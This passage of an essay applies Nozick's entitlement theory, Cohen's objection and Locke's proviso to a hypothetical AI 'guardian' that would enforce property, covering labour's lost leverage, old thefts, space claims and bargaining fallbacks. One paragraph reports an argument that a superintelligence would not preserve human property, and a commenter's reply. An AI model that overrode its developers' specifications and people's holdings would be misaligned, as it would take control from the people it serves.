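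In his best-known argument, Nozick lets readers start from whatever distribution they think fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, it is hard to see how the new distribution could be unjust. A society determined to keep the original distribution would have to keep taking money back or forbid what Nozick called "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

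The philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to make the worst-off as well off as possible, replied that a fair system announces its taxes in advance, so Chamberlain was only ever entitled to what those taxes left him. Nozick's defenders can answer that such a system has to keep changing its taxes as the economy changes unexpectedly. Advanced AI might force many of these tax changes, though it would also make the results of leaving taxes alone much harder to predict.

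Nozick never wrote out his three principles, and called each a "complicated truth". The designers of a guardian would need to write them out so that the guardian could tell an owner from a thief.

### Cohen's objection

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that protecting property protects some people's freedom but restricts other people's. Suppose I have nowhere to live and pitch a tent in your large garden. The police will remove me by force, so your freedom to control the garden comes at the expense of my freedom to use it. People with no property face this kind of interference almost everywhere they go.

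One libertarian reply is that freedom means doing what one has a right to do. I had no right to camp in your garden, so the police took no freedom from me. Cohen answered that, on this definition, prison does not make a justly convicted murderer less free. The definition also means libertarians cannot defend property on the grounds that it increases freedom, because they need to know who owns what before they can tell who is free.

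A better reply is that every system of ownership restricts somebody. If the garden belonged to everyone, a person who wanted to grow vegetables there undisturbed would lose out. On this reply Cohen's point is correct, and the dispute becomes which restrictions are justified. The Chamberlain argument survives, since it is only a challenge to explain how an injustice could arise from fair shares and free choices.

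Cohen's objection makes it harder to say that a guardian merely keeps the peace. If it removed my tent from someone else's land, it would be using force against someone who had hurt nobody. Today people without homes can often sleep in places where they have no right to be, because nobody gets round to moving them, but they could not do so under a guardian that enforced every property title.

### When labour loses its value

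Workers have been able to change the distribution of property partly because other people needed them. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and earns 60. A strike costs the employer 40 a day, which gives the employer a reason to settle. If a machine can do the same work for 10 a day, the employer makes 50 a day more during the strike than before it.

The right to vote may also depend on this kind of leverage. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that human labour will become worthless soon after AI can do everything people can, and that those who can spend the most on computing will then have the greatest cognitive abilities. *How to make the future better* adds that this loss of leverage could turn even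 democracies into autocracies.

Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of American gross domestic income, which still gives workers a great deal of bargaining power. That share has fallen since its peak around 1970, but the decline began long before modern AI, and labour's share also falls when profits or rents rise for other reasons, so the decline doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers.

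*Dos Capital* lists conditions under which inequality would grow without limit. Among them, AI and robots replace all labour, capital keeps earning high returns, governments redistribute little, and everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. War, revolution and confiscation have often prevented the last of these, but a guardian could make it true. Suppose one family starts with ten times as much capital as another, and its capital grows by 5 per cent a year while the other's grows by 2 per cent. After a century without interruption, the ratio is

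10 × (1.05 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 180.

*On owning galaxies* argues that human property is unlikely to survive superintelligence, because property has always rested on force. The Aztecs' gold, for example, did little to help them against the Spanish. It adds that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of property that existed when it was built. A commenter replied that AI systems will probably keep following their developers' specifications, and that shareholders and governments would object to one that ignored the law. A guardian's makers would decide whether it protected existing property, and they would probably own much of that property themselves.

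*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about keeping existing institutions. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, including falling wages and concentrated capital, but he was wrong to expect a crisis. Property rights and freedom of contract produced growth, and democratic government helped industrial countries avoid the worst outcomes. That history is good evidence against abolishing property in a panic, but weaker evidence for a Nozickian guardian, because democracies used taxes that Nozick would have forbidden and industry needed workers.

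A guardian like Neyman's, which leaves domestic matters to governments, would let them keep taxing. *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the government pays each person a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Nobody living on that would be poor, but if a later government cut the payment, they would have no work to withhold, and the guardian would stop them from rebelling.

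### What the proviso would require

Locke let people take unowned land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Under Nozick's version of this proviso, taking something must not leave others worse off than they would otherwise be. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to a man whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even though he did nothing to cause it. A researcher who invents a cure, however, may set his own price, because without him there would be no cure.

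An AI company resembles the researcher when it comes to its models, but it also needs land, minerals and electricity. If machines outbid people for farmland and power, the owners of those resources begin to look like the man with the last water hole.

Owners who breach the proviso may keep their property if they compensate the people they have made worse off. How much they owe depends on the baseline used to measure the loss, which Nozick never spelled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several possible baselines.

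| Baseline | What she would have | What she is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had ever owned natural resources | 5 | 0 |
| Natural resources return to common use now | 12 | 4 |
| Everything returns to common use now, including machines | 500 | 492 |

The last figure would fall if nobody maintained machines that everyone owned. Nozick had a low baseline in mind and thought free markets would easily meet it. With a low baseline, the proviso guarantees a modest minimum even if the owners have millions, while with the highest one it comes close to giving everyone a share of the AI economy.

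Nozick could count this compensation as part of protecting rights, so a guardian that enforced it might still be minimal in principle. In practice, its job would be much larger than watching for armies and engineered viruses, because it would have to know how well off everyone was, estimate how they would have lived in a hypothetical world, and collect the difference from owners.

### Old thefts

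Rectifying past injustices would give the guardian still more work. If A took B's goat yesterday, A should give it back. But conquest, slavery and fraud are part of the history of almost all property, and most of the people involved are dead. Suppose that 150 years ago someone stole land worth 100 dollars. The debt is now about 8,400 dollars at 3 per cent compound interest, or about 151,000 dollars at 5 per cent.

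The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people should perhaps let old injustices go when they lack the information to correct them. A superintelligence would weaken that excuse because it might work out from scattered records who took what from whom, though it couldn't discover which interest rate was fair for calculating compensation.

Nozick suggested a rougher approach, in which a state could tax groups that had probably gained from past injustices and pay groups that had probably lost. He accepted that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a time. By his theory, a guardian that protected all present holdings from its first day would be protecting some stolen goods.

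Designers could leave rectification to national governments, but each government can tax only its own residents. Much of the wealth that colonial powers took is now in other countries, so the victims' descendants would depend on those countries' goodwill.

### Claims to space

Nobody owns the stars, so there are no past thefts to correct or existing titles to protect. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but leaves them free to explore and use it. Since 2015 the United States has allowed its citizens to own resources they extract there. According to *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026), President Trump went further on 3 November 2026 with a proclamation asserting America's right to settle the solar system under American law.

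The simplest rule is first possession, under which whoever reaches something first keeps it. A guardian enforcing this rule would have to decide how much the first arrival owns. Nozick illustrated the difficulty by asking whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea.

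First possession also encourages a wasteful race. If ten equally matched countries compete for resources worth 1,000, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and might spend up to 100 trying, so together they could spend as much as the prize is worth. If they are unequally matched, the leader takes nearly everything. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock out its rivals. *How to make the future better* warns that seizing unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by giving the leader perhaps a billion times as much energy.

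In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that the watchman ban premature claims to space. It would stop Singapore from sending probes to a region of space even if other countries had agreed to sell it their claims. Neyman has not worked out how space should later become available. Until someone does, the ban would restrain the countries best able to expand and preserve the other countries' chance to do so later.

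According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project's rules would distribute shares of resources widely among people, who could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. One version releases a tenth of the resources now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. The post objects to letting people sell. In the 1990s, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. In space, such inequality could affect how long people live, since someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

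This is the Chamberlain argument on a larger scale. People start with fair shares, trade freely and end up very unequal. Nozick would see no injustice in that. Under the post's proposal, the shares could not be sold, as is often the case with pension rights and human organs. A guardian enforcing that rule would also have to stop disguised sales, such as thousand-year leases.

The post also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving more distant regions for later. If resources were spread evenly, this first region would hold one thousandth of the resources within 10,000 light-years. Later generations could then correct an unfair first round. But a reader pointed out that people might clone themselves to collect more shares, so the guardian would also need a rule about who counts as a separate person.

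| Rule | Who tends to gain | What the guardian has to police |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | Countries with the most rockets | Who arrived first, and how much they took |
| Ban on premature claims | Countries that would have lost a race | Launches, and the date the ban ends |
| Shares people can sell | People already rich on Earth | Ownership records |
| Shares nobody can sell | People who would have sold cheaply | Private bargains |

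### Bargaining when war is forbidden

Countries could negotiate over space instead of dividing it by a rule. But if the talks fail, a guardian that forbids war leaves them without that last resort, so its designers have to choose another fallback, as one of Neyman's readers pointed out.

A simple model of bargaining shows how much this matters. Two countries divide resources worth 100. Each gets at least what it would have if the talks failed, and they split the rest equally:

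A's share = A's fallback + (100 − A's fallback − B's fallback) ÷ 2.

Suppose a war would destroy 40 of the 100, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning the remaining 60. A's fallback is then 36 and B's is 24. Suppose also that A has most of the rockets but only a fifth of the two countries' combined population.

| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
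| War | 36 | 24 | 56 | 44 |
| First possession, with 5 wasted in the race | 90 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Nobody may claim anything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Shares by population | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The guardian never tells either country what to accept, and peace holds in the last three cases. Yet A's share ranges from 20 to 92.5, depending on which fallback the guardian's designers chose. Each government could work this out before signing, so they would start arguing over space while still drafting the mandate. Even the ban on claims favors a country that is comfortable on Earth, because it can wait longer than a poor one.

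The same reasoning applies within a country. Today, if the rich and the poor fail to agree on taxes, the poor can strike or, at the extreme, revolt. Once machines do the work and a guardian prevents revolt, the poor can fall back only on what the law already gives them.

### In what sense a guardian could be neutral

Nozick considered the charge that a minimal state favours the rich. He replied that a rule is not biased merely because it benefits some people more than others. A ban on rape may protect women more than men, but the reason for it has nothing to do with favouring women.

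This reply works well for a guardian that stops plagues and massacres. It works for existing property only if the owners are entitled to it, which again depends on the proviso and on past thefts. Space has no owners yet, so a rule that favours the countries with the most rockets needs some other defence.

A guardian could be neutral in a more limited way by protecting present holdings without making them permanent. It would stop a mob from seizing a factory, and also stop its owner from using armed robots to keep out the tax collector. Taxes, courts and treaties could then change who owned what, and the guardian would protect the new owners in the same way.

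The guardian's makers would still have to decide whose votes could change the rules. One vote per country would favour small countries, one vote per person would favour India and China, and requiring the major powers to agree would favour whichever of them prefers the status quo. People who could no longer strike or revolt would depend on that decision the most, and if they had no say before the guardian was switched on, they might have no way to get one afterwards.
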